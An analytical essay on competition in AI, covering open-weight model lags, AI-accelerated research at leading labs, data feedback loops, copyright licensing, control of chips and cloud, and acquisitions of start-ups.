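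Benchmarks may make trailing developers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a much longer lag on those whose questions are secret. Developers can tune a model to a published test, sometimes unintentionally, when its questions end up in the training data.

| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Combined benchmark index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
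| Epoch AI | Combined capability index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Even the longest of these lags is short compared with the decades it took industrial leaders to lose their places. The gap in quality has narrowed too. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged four benchmarks, scaling each so that the best result of its era scored 100. Llama 2, the leading open model of 2023, scored 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not the best closed model. By December 2024, the open model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o.

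A leading developer's nearest challenger may be another closed developer, whose lag is shorter than any in the table. Open-weight models affect the leader mostly by limiting what it can charge for all but its newest capabilities.

A short lag also weakens the motive that slowed disk-drive makers. A developer that holds back a better model to protect sales of its current one will lose those sales to a competitor within a few months. Because entry is close to certain, the incumbent has nearly as much to gain from innovating as the challenger does.

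### When progress speeds up

A lag that stays the same in months becomes more valuable as progress accelerates. If capability multiplies by G every year and the follower is L months behind, the leader's edge is

G^(L/12)

If rivals lag by three months, the leader has a 1.3-fold edge when capability triples every year and a 2.3-fold edge when it grows thirtyfold. Capability isn't a single quantity, but one concrete measure is the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla's figures imply that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. With a lag of 4.4 months, the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can.

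In all these cases the follower reaches the leader's present level on the same schedule as before. To pull away in time as well, the leader has to speed up more than its followers do. If the leader advances at a pace l and the follower at a pace f, the lag grows each year by

12 × (1 − f/l) months

Suppose the leader advances at twice the historical pace and the follower at 1.4 times the historical pace. A three-month lag grows to 6.6 months after one year and 10.2 months after two. If capability historically tripled every year, the leader's now grows ninefold a year, and over the two years it rises from 1.7 times the follower's to 6.5 times. If both firms speed up equally, the lag stays at three months.

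AI that does AI research is the most plausible reason a leading developer would speed up more than its rivals. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the increase doesn't measure ability alone.

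Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to customers. In September, OpenAI said in an earlier report, *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output.

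The agents have become a large research expense. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day in October at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI pays only the cost of running its own models, while a follower that rents them pays the list price. This gives the leader a small advantage from scale in research as well as in sales. OpenAI's researchers evidently value the agents highly, since the median respondent in a company survey would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep them.

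The best outside estimate of the overall effect comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not surprise them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

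METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. The difference could mean that Anthropic is pulling away from the rest, but METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

The report prompted the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to bring its dates forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their extrapolations range from February 2027 to mid-2028. They define the milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at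 virtually all tasks before 2028.

Forecasts of this kind have been changing quickly. Less than three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive model, the speed-up the group now infers from METR's work had less than a 4% chance. That surprise is a reason both to take the acceleration seriously and to avoid relying too heavily on any particular date.

### Would followers speed up too?

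Developers behind the leader can also use AI to do research. A developer three months behind has agents about as good as the leader's were three months ago, or can rent the leader's current public model. If research tools spread as quickly as other capabilities have, automation speeds up every developer and the lag stays roughly the same.

However, leading developers keep their best models to themselves for a time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the companies have stronger models internally than the public can use, and run them with vastly more compute. Raschka likewise warns that private models may have reached the reference scores before public ones did. A developer that used its best model only for its own research would lose sales, but it would also prevent rivals from distilling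 the model.

Developers are also guarding their methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Published research and staff mobility may therefore help followers less than in the past. But Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

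Compute limits how much research the agents can do, because somebody has to run the experiments that they design. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Ten times as much labour, human or artificial, then speeds up progress only 3.5 times if compute stays the same. A company that gets more out of its researchers has a good reason to buy them more compute. Once Tadepalli allows for this, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. But training compute is different from the compute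 used for experiments, so both claims may be true.

A compute limit slows the leader but does not necessarily help others catch up. By the same formula, a follower with as much research labour as the leader but a tenth of the compute progresses at about 35% of the leader's speed. The follower's AI researchers can make up for a shortage of human talent, which used to be one of the main obstacles for a new developer, but not for a shortage of chips. Automation could therefore make the ranking of developers match the ranking of their compute more closely than it does now.

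Diminishing returns make it easier for followers to keep up. Suppose the last doubling of capability took 12 months, and the improved model makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the next doubling is 1.3 times as hard, it takes 10.4 months, and progress accelerates. If it is 1.7 times as hard, it takes 13.6 months, and progress slows even though the model is better at research. The leader reaches the harder problems first, while its followers are still working on problems that someone has already solved. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, and Lorica adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year. Outsiders can't check that finding, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

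The public record does not yet show a leader pulling away. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag at release is the shortest of the five that Raschka lists, and it came about a year into the acceleration that METR measured. The best open developers have therefore been speeding up roughly in step with the frontier, unless private models have moved much further ahead of public ones over the same year.

A wider technical lead would also have to be worth something to customers. Mozilla's comparison suggests that open models are now good enough for tasks of under eight hours, that closed models are needed mainly for tasks of eight to twelve hours, and that open models will be able to handle those too in about four months. A bank that wants an agent to check loan applications gains little from a model that can work unsupervised for a week, but a drug company looking for new compounds might pay a great deal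 for one. A lead of a few months is therefore worth more when more of the economy's valuable work is beyond what last quarter's models can do.

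## Data advantages and their limits

A follower that can pay for training still lacks the leader's users and the data they generate. In a data feedback loop, a firm uses records of what people do with its product to improve it, and the better product attracts more people. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, give Google Maps as an example. Drivers' phones reveal how fast traffic is moving, which improves the app's predictions, so more drivers use it and supply more data.

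The feedback loop can fail at any step. A user's behaviour may reveal little about what the user wanted, or the firm may learn it too late. In *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, Hagiu (2024) considers naturally strong loops rare. Google's search engine has a strong loop because each click gives an immediate signal and software learns from it. The loop is weak in credit scoring because a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

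### Learning across users and about one user

Google Maps learns across users, so one driver's data improve the predictions for everybody. A Nest thermostat learns within a user, adapting to one household's habits without improving predictions for other households. If the household buys another brand, the new thermostat has to learn its habits from scratch. Hagiu and Wright describe this as a switching cost that grows with use.

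In their model, two firms with equal costs compete on price in every period. With learning across users, firm i's product is worth

sᵢ + fᵢ(Nᵢ)

to a customer, where sᵢ is its value before any learning, Nᵢ is the number of periods in which the firm has served the market, and fᵢ is its learning curve. Learning stops at a threshold, beyond which more data add nothing.

Suppose an incumbent has reached its threshold and its product is worth $15 a year to each customer. An entrant's product would be worth $10 in its first year, $13 in its second and $17 a year from then on. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, the entrant's early shortfall costs $6.80 per customer in today's money and its later advantage is worth $16.20, so it can afford to subsidise its first customers, and it takes the market. If its product levelled off at $15.50, the later advantage would be worth only about $4,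 and the incumbent would keep the market.

The condition for winning is the same when firms use each customer's data only to improve the product for that customer, but the winner earns less. Each customer knows that a strong alternative will keep prices down later, so the winner has to offer a better deal to keep them. Learning from each customer and learning across customers can together protect an incumbent more than either does alone, because people who expect a product to adapt to them also want to choose the one that other people will be improving. Hagiu and Wright think this gives Google a network effect in search, even though anyone can switch to Bing for free. If most people expect others to stay with the incumbent, that belief can keep a better entrant out.

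Learning across users protects an incumbent even when its customers have no loyalty, provided that an entrant can neither match its data nor finance the early losses. Learning within users only helps the incumbent keep the customers it already has. A person choosing an AI assistant for the first time has no history with any assistant, so this second kind of protection is weak while a market is growing quickly and becomes stronger once most people have chosen.

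### The shape of the learning curve

Prediction error often follows a power law in which error is proportional to n^−b, where n is the number of examples and a larger b means error falls more steeply. Ten times the data cuts the error by about 21% if b is 0.1 and by about 68% if b is 0.5. Both curves in the table start at an error rate of 10%.

| Examples | Error rate if b = 0.1 | Error rate if b = 0.5 |
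|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| 100,000 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 1 million | 5.0% | 0.3% |

On the shallow curve, an entrant with a tenth of the incumbent's data can match the incumbent if its algorithm makes 21% fewer errors on the same data. On the steep curve, that algorithm would only make up for having about 1.6 times less data, so the entrant would still be far behind.

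But a steep curve also leaves less error to remove as data accumulates. Between 100,000 and a million examples, the error rate falls by 1.3 percentage points on the shallow curve and only 0.7 on the steep one. If customers stop noticing errors once the rate falls below 1%, a rival on the steep curve needs 100,000 examples to satisfy them, and the incumbent's other 900,000 give it no competitive advantage. On the shallow curve, reaching 1% would take ten trillion examples, so no firm would get there. The incumbent would keep a small lead indefinitely, though a better algorithm could erase it.

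Data also lose value as they age. *Time and the Value of Data* (2022) measured how much recent text would train a next-word predictor as well as a given amount of old text. Text lost about half its value in seven to eight years. If the decline continued at that rate, a firm that had collected the same amount of text every year for 30 years would have only about 2.5 times as much useful data as one that had done so for five. An old archive therefore protects a firm from rivals less than its size suggests, and less than a larger flow of new data would.

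### What search engines and Amazon gain from data

Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found that a search engine learns more from each search when it knows more about the people searching. An earlier draft, Schaefer and Sapi's *Data Network Effects* (2019), covers about 80 million Yahoo searches by 29 million users over 32 days in 2010. It measures quality by the share of searches in which the user's last click was on the top unpaid result.

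For search terms that began with a score of 25% and attracted 10,000 searches during the month, the score rose by about 8 percentage points if users had relatively long search histories and about 4.8 points if their histories were short. Even the longer histories were brief, averaging roughly five recorded searches, compared with three for the shorter ones. Additional searches brought diminishing returns in both groups. The study did not use random assignment, so terms popular with heavy users may have been easier to improve for other reasons.

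An experiment on Cliqz, a small German search engine, isolates the effect of data better. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) had the company keep its algorithm fixed while varying how much of its past click data the algorithm could use, from 0.1% to all of it. The sample contained 5,000 queries from German users in April 2020, drawn from five bands of popularity. Nearly 600 people then rated the results for 493 of those queries without knowing which search engine had produced them.

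For popular queries, quality stopped improving at about 20% of Cliqz's data, and the results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic, quality was much lower and still rising when the algorithm used all of Cliqz's data. Cliqz received a typical rare query about once a week, but a search engine with a thousand times as many users would receive it about a thousand times a week. A large user base therefore gives a search engine enough data on many rare queries that more would barely improve the results.

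Cliqz could therefore match Google on the queries it saw often and still offer a worse service overall. It announced its closure soon after the experiment. Klein and colleagues don't know whether more data would have let Cliqz match Google on rare queries, because Google may also have a better algorithm for them. Their experiment probably understates the value of data, since they did not retrain the algorithm on the smaller amounts of data.

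Other evidence is mixed. In a Chinese experiment that Klein and colleagues describe, Lei, Chen and Sen cut a small search engine off from the market leader's data. Clicks on its search suggestions fell by 4.6%, a noticeable but survivable loss. Chiou and Tucker, whose work Schaefer and Sapi summarise, found no sign that search results got worse when search engines had to delete users' data sooner.

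Amazon's sales forecasts show that the kind of data matters as well as the amount. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues separated the effect of a longer sales history for one product from the effect of more products in the same category. Longer histories improved forecasts, with diminishing returns, but more products made no noticeable difference. A small retailer selling ten kinds of umbrella would therefore forecast demand for each about as well as one selling a thousand, once it had built up similar sales histories.

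### When data make large firms larger

Farboodi, Mihet and colleagues (2019), in *Big Data and Firm Dynamics*, ask how such effects change the sizes of firms across an industry. In their model, a firm has to guess the best way to make its product, and the answer drifts over time. Better guesses raise quality. A firm with capital k receives

n = z × k^α

data points from its previous period's production, where k^α is its output and z is how much data it collects per unit sold. A larger firm therefore guesses better, which makes investment more profitable, so it grows and collects more data. Firms also produce more than today's profits would justify because the additional sales teach them something.

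Diminishing returns to data limit a large firm's advantage. With the paper's illustrative values, a firm that learns only from its past results settles at about 43% of the highest attainable quality. One data point per period raises this to 74%, ten raise it to about 95%, and a hundred to over 99%. At a fixed market price, and ignoring the motive to experiment, capital rises with the square of quality, so going from no data points to one would nearly triple the firm's size, while going from ten to a hundred would add about 9%.

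Data therefore help large firms extend their lead most when smaller rivals have very little data. In the simulated economy, which starts with the sizes of American firms, introducing data makes the largest firms substantially larger. The model's parameter values are mostly round numbers chosen for convenience, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. Firms in the model also can't buy data, though doing so would help small firms catch up.

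A small firm can still overtake a large one if it learns more from each sale (a higher z). It makes poor products and loses money at first, but eventually grows faster. This happens sooner when the best technique changes quickly, because the incumbent's old data lose their value. The entrant needs investors willing to cover its early losses, as in Hagiu and Wright's model, and if it can find them, the incumbent's head start in data is much less secure.

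### What is different about AI models

All these measurements come from systems older than today's AI models. A comparable test for chatbots or coding agents would require developers' private records, so for now the evidence is indirect. ChatGPT had a long head start among consumers, but Anthropic's models set several of the record scores in Raschka's index. Developers of open-weight models don't see what people do with copies on their own machines, and they trail the leaders by months. A large user base has evidently not been necessary for building a strong model, though it could still determine which product handles unusual tasks best.

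A new AI developer can start with much of the same public text as the leaders, whereas a new search engine cannot start with Google's click records. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2025) argues that open and commercial sources already give developers the training data they need. Radsch's *Layered Data Layered Power* (2026) instead argues that market power increasingly lies in control over how firms will generate and share data in future. Both can be right, because access to existing web pages does not give a start-up the data that people will generate by using a rival's agent.

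Synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model, can replace some user records. A developer can have a model write programming problems, attempt each one many times and keep the solutions that pass automated tests. This requires chips instead of users, so it weakens a data advantage while making compute more valuable. It works less well where no program can check the answer, as with tactful advice to a grieving customer. Distillation is another way for trailing firms to replace user data.

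Records of agents' work may be more valuable than chat logs. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but a coding agent's record can show which files the agent read, where it went wrong, whether the tests passed and what the programmer changed afterwards. Workplaces also have many unusual programs and exceptions, which resemble Cliqz's rare queries. If agents fail mainly on such cases, the developer with the most customers will see more of them and could improve its agents faster.

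An AI developer's ability to learn from its customers depends on its contracts. Hagiu notes that OpenAI and others offer companies separate customised models, which improve as employees use them but don't share what they learn with the general model. Such a model makes it harder for the customer to switch developers, but it doesn't help the developer attract other customers. A feedback loop across many companies requires their permission to pool the data, and a bank has little reason to help train an agent that its competitors will buy.

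The legal scholar Hovenkamp points out that data from one product can also improve a firm's other AI products. A large technology company might use data from its email service to train an assistant to schedule meetings before the assistant has any users, while a start-up with one product has to persuade users to connect their accounts.

### Memory and portability

An assistant that remembers a user's projects and preferences has the same advantage as the thermostat, but its memory may be easier to move. If the memory consists of written notes, the user can copy them into a rival product. But a company can't simply take the changes a provider has made to a model's parameters to suit it and load them into another provider's model.

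Suppose an employee needs 20 hours to teach a new AI assistant what the old one knew, and an hour is worth $50. A rival has to offer an advantage worth $1,000 to make switching worthwhile. If the employee can export notes that replace 15 of those hours, the rival has to offer an advantage worth only $250. For a company with 10,000 such employees, the switching cost falls from $10 million to $2.5 million.

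Portability rules have to specify who owns the records. Hagiu points out that activity logs contain the provider's data as well as the user's. A full transcript includes the assistant's answers, so transferring it could also let the new provider train its own models on them (distillation). A rule limited to the user's own words and files would avoid this, but would transfer less of what the assistant had learned.

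Compulsory sharing among competitors is more contentious. The European Union's Digital Markets Act lets rival search engines request query data from the largest ones, and Klein and colleagues see their results as support for this rule. They cite a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which a challenger without data doesn't innovate, because the leader can copy any improvement more cheaply. Sharing data then encourages both firms to invest. Hagiu and Wright find that sharing can leave customers worse off, because firms that expect to share their data gain less from winning customers and so offer them smaller subsidies. Sharing data that a firm has already collected as a by-product carries less of this risk than committing to share data it collects in future.

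### The price of rights

Developers may also have to pay for text they once copied freely. On 29 September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. The court held that this was not fair use, the exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without consent. It distinguished the tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI on copyrighted text is fair use remains open, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026). Two California judges ruled for AI companies on fair use in June 2025, although one said that such copying would often be illegal.

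The ROSS case shows why a market for licences may not help a challenger when the incumbent owns the data. As in the earlier patent example, the incumbent may lose more from the challenger's entry than the challenger could pay for a licence. A newspaper has no such reason to turn away an AI start-up, unless it expects the start-up's product to replace its own.

In July 2026, a court gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. That is about 0.16% of the $965 billion valuation that *Forbes* used for the company, but it would bankrupt a start-up worth $1 billion. The settlement does not set a price for lawful training, because it covered claims over piracy, and a developer that buys its books avoids liability for piracy.

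If licences become necessary, their effect on entry will depend on how owners charge for them. A flat fee of $1.5 billion would come to $1.50 per user for a developer with a billion users and $150 per user for one with 10 million, so it would favour the large developer, as training costs do. Exclusive licences would be worse for challengers, because a leader with more to lose could outbid them. The OECD lists exclusive data partnerships among the main risks to competition in AI.

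A royalty of 2% of revenue, by contrast, would be $1 million for a developer with sales of $50 million and $1 billion for one with sales of $50 billion, so it would leave their relative costs unchanged. But publishers may prefer a few large contracts to hundreds of small ones to negotiate and audit. If so, small developers would need a collective licence, like those that let small radio stations play recorded music.

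## Control of chips, cloud, customers and start-ups

A developer that can pay for training and find enough data still needs chips, data centres and customers, and a few large technology companies control much of all three. Such a company can stay dominant without the best model. Apple has no frontier model of its own, but it decides which assistant comes built into more than two billion devices. In January 2026 it chose Google's Gemini models to power a new version of Siri, reportedly for about $1 billion a year. If another developer overtakes Google, Apple can change suppliers and keep its customers.

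*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) divides the industry into five layers: chips, cloud infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. The American giants in the study operated in two of these layers on average in the early 2000s and now operate in three or four.

### Chips

Nvidia had about 90% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, in 2023, according to figures from the economists Gambacorta and Shreeti cited by the OECD. A Chinese news report from August 2026, 财联社's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), still gives it about 90% of AI accelerators, the wider class of chips built for AI. But Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google, and the chips they are betting* (2026) puts its share of all AI computing power at about three-fifths. That total includes the chips Google and Amazon design for their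 own data centres, which make up much of the remainder in Epoch AI's data.

Nvidia's prices give its customers a reason to design their own chips. A top Nvidia chip sells for about $30,000, and the company's profit margin is about 75%, roughly 20 points above its nearest competitor's. Suppose an equally good chip costs $2 billion to design and $15,000 each to make. A cloud firm that needs a million chips would save $13 billion by designing its own. A start-up that needs 10,000 would save $150 million on the chips but spend $2 billion on the design. Only the largest buyers can avoid Nvidia's prices this way, so Nvidia's decline could strengthen the cloud giants. Epoch AI found that Google already held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own chips.

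Smaller challengers can still benefit if the giants sell their chips to others, as Google and Amazon have begun to do. About 150 companies are also designing more than 200 AI chips, many for running models rather than training them. Nvidia's defences include its software, which many AI programs depend on, and its long-standing claim on production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips.

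Government policy can displace a dominant firm even when its rivals can't. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese-made chips have passed half of China's AI chip market, although Nvidia still leads in frontier training there. American export controls and Beijing's preference for domestic suppliers probably explain more of that shift than improvements in Chinese chips do.

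### Cloud and data centres

Gambacorta and Shreeti estimated that the three largest cloud firms had 74% of the market in 2023. Synergy Research Group's regular series uses a different measure and gives lower figures. Its *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts the top three's share of spending at 61% in the third quarter of 2023 and 63% two years later. Their share was back at 61% by the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy figures in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

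| Cloud firm | Share, third quarter of 2025 | Share, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

The market shares of the top three cloud firms moved by 7 percentage points in total, but their order stayed the same. The market grew by 55% in a year, to $168 billion a quarter, so the three firms' combined cloud sales rose by about half even though they lost share. SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, entered the top ten for the first time with 3%, and Anthropic entered with 2%. Synergy's chief analyst expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

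Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent compute, increased theirs faster than the industry did in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips on long contracts. These contracts protect it from sudden price rises but leave it without data centres of its own when they expire.

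*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four largest spenders, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, expect their capital investment to reach $720–740 billion in 2026. That exceeds the earlier forecast of $660 billion for five firms. Few challengers could match this spending, but it is also dangerous for the companies themselves. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at five firms was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months. If demand for AI disappoints, the firms that built the most will have the most unused capacity and debt, and some could lose their dominant positions.

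### Refusing to supply a rival

Foreclosure means denying a rival an input it needs or a route to customers. Whether this is profitable depends on the rival's alternatives. Suppose a cloud firm earns $1 billion a year by renting chips to a developer whose model competes with its own. If the cloud firm ends the contract and the developer can't find other chips, the developer's customers, worth $5 billion a year in profit, will need a new model. The cloud firm gains if more than a fifth of that business moves to its own model. But if another cloud firm has spare chips, the developer can move there, and the first firm loses $1 billion a year without gaining those customers.

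During a chip shortage, a developer turned away by a cloud firm has nowhere else to go. The cloud firm loses almost no money by refusing, because it can rent the same chips to somebody else.

Owners of data centres have nevertheless rented to direct competitors during the boom. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceX's AI business, which makes the rival Grok models. Clearer refusals to supply competitors have come from companies that control models and applications. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than a week's notice, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the start-up, which made a programming tool. Windsurf could still offer other developers' models, but many programmers wanted Claude.

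From January 2026, Meta's terms for businesses on WhatsApp excluded other companies' general-purpose chatbots, which cut those companies off from customers there and left Meta's own assistant without a rival in the app. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp. They could still use ChatGPT's own app, so the exclusion probably did more harm to small chatbot companies that few people would seek out.

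### Bundles, defaults and early access

Bundling makes it harder for rivals to sell a competing product. In January 2025 Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to its American consumer Office subscriptions and raised the price by $3 a month. For someone who wants Office anyway, a separate assistant at $20 a month has to be worth at least $17 a month more than Copilot. Australia's competition authority sued Microsoft that October, alleging that it had hidden a cheaper plan without Copilot from about 2.7 million customers. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds.

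Default placement works because many people never change what comes with a device. Google's antitrust trial revealed in April 2025 that the company was paying Samsung to preinstall Gemini on its phones. SKEMA's *What if OpenAI Shaped AI… but Never Claimed the Throne?* (2026) attributes a rise of about 30% in Gemini's monthly users between August and November 2025 to Google's distribution through search, Android and office software. Google also released a popular image generator and a stronger model in those months, so placement may explain only part of the increase. ChatGPT reached 800 million weekly users without being the default assistant on any major phone operating system.

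Selective access to the best models can give incumbents a head start in other industries. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to a group that included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic had a good safety reason, because these companies run software that billions of people use and could repair flaws before attackers found them. But smaller security companies and banks had to compete without the model. The OECD warns that such access can favour large incumbents in cloud computing, operating systems, cybersecurity and finance. The advantage lasts until a comparable model goes on general sale, which would take months rather than years if rivals keep catching up at the recent rate.

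### Why integration can lower prices

A firm that operates in several layers may also serve customers better. Suppose a unit of AI service costs $20 to supply, all of it the cost of making the chips, and customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars. A chip monopolist selling to a cloud monopolist would charge it $60 a unit. The cloud firm would add a markup and charge customers $80. Customers would buy 20 units, and the two firms would make a combined profit of $1,200.

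A single firm doing both jobs would charge $60, sell 40 units and earn $1,600. Customers pay less and profits are higher, because each of the separate firms ignores how its markup reduces the other's sales. Economists call this problem double marginalisation. Frost and colleagues add that integrated firms can share costs between layers, and that the extra profit may pay for more innovation.

The same saving makes it harder for a challenger to compete in only one layer. An independent cloud firm that still pays $60 for its chips cannot profitably match the integrated firm's $60 price. It has to find a cheaper chip supplier or enter both markets at once. Vertical integration can therefore benefit today's customers while lowering the displacement hazard.

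### Buying a challenger

In a killer acquisition, an incumbent buys a young rival and shuts down its product. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma looked for such deals in the pharmaceutical industry, using data on more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. Drugs are suited to this research because records show whether development continues after an acquisition. The economists counted a project as overlapping with the buyer's products if it treated the same type of illness through the same biological mechanism.

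Acquired drug projects were about 23% less likely to continue in development if the buyer had a competing drug. For example, if 20 in every 100 projects would otherwise have continued, about 15 would. The effect was concentrated among buyers that had more profit to protect because they faced little competition and their patents had years left to run. Deals involving competing drugs also clustered just below the size at which companies had to notify the American authorities. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions they studied were killer acquisitions, in which the buyer aimed to shut down a competing project.

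Fewer than a quarter of the start-ups' inventors ended up working for the acquirer, which makes it less likely that buyers were moving scientists to better projects. The evidence for killer acquisitions is therefore fairly strong in pharmaceuticals. Software has no equivalent of a drug's mechanism or its trial stages, so nobody has an equally clean estimate for AI.

An acquisition can also prevent turnover even when the buyer keeps the product running. Facebook bought Instagram, which had 13 employees, for $1 billion in 2012 and turned it into one of the world's most popular apps. After the sale, Instagram could no longer grow into a company that displaced Facebook. A count of discontinued products would miss this case, so the figures above understate how often acquisitions remove potential leaders.

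### Licensing the technology and hiring the founders

Large AI firms have often hired a start-up's leaders and licensed its technology instead of buying the company. The prices below come from press reports.

| Date | Large firm | Start-up | Price | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft | Inflection AI | $650 million | A smaller firm selling AI to businesses |
| August 2024 | Google | Character.AI | $2.7 billion | The chatbot service, under new leaders |
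| June 2025 | Meta | Scale AI | $14.3 billion, for a 49% stake | A data supplier that lost business from Google and OpenAI |
| July 2025 | Google | Windsurf | $2.4 billion | The product and most of the staff |
| December 2025 | Nvidia | Groq | $20 billion | A cloud service |

The start-up remains a separate company on paper, so the deal may avoid the review that a purchase would receive. The Groq deal best fits the worry about challengers. Groq competed with Nvidia by designing chips that run models quickly, and its founder had helped create Google's AI chips. Nvidia's licence is not exclusive, but other licensees would get the designs without many of the engineers who understand them.

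Google's deal with Windsurf removed one potential rival but helped another to grow. After OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf collapsed and Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Cognition, a young challenger, bought the rest of the company within days. One of Cognition's founders joined the *Forbes* 400 the following year.

Payouts of this size also encourage people to found companies. If ten start-ups each have a 3% chance of becoming a leader within a decade, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26%. If incumbents absorb three of them, that chance falls to 19%, but if the hope of such a deal also leads to five more start-ups, it rises to 31%. This assumes that all start-ups are equally promising, but incumbents are more likely to pick the best ones. Founders who hope for a sale may also design products that suit a buyer rather than threaten it.

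### Cloud firms' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

Established technology companies have paid for much of the competition in AI models. *Big techs' AI empire*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti, reports that these companies supplied a third of the capital that AI firms raised in 2023, and nearly 67% of the capital that went to generative AI firms. Frost and colleagues find that the American technology giants accounted for nearly 70% of recent deals in AI models. In a January 2025 report on Microsoft, Amazon and Google's partnerships with AI developers, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that the developers had to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services.

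OpenAI is an example of how tightly such a relationship can bind a challenger. In 2025 it agreed to spend another $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft ended up with a 27% stake and rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, as SKEMA describes. OpenAI still gained some independence. It signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025, and its products now compete with Microsoft's.

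A stake also protects the investor if the challenger wins. Suppose OpenAI's success took $100 billion from the value of Microsoft's other businesses but added $400 billion to OpenAI's value. A 27% stake would gain $108 billion, leaving Microsoft slightly richer. Microsoft could therefore remain on a list of the most valuable companies even if OpenAI displaced its products.

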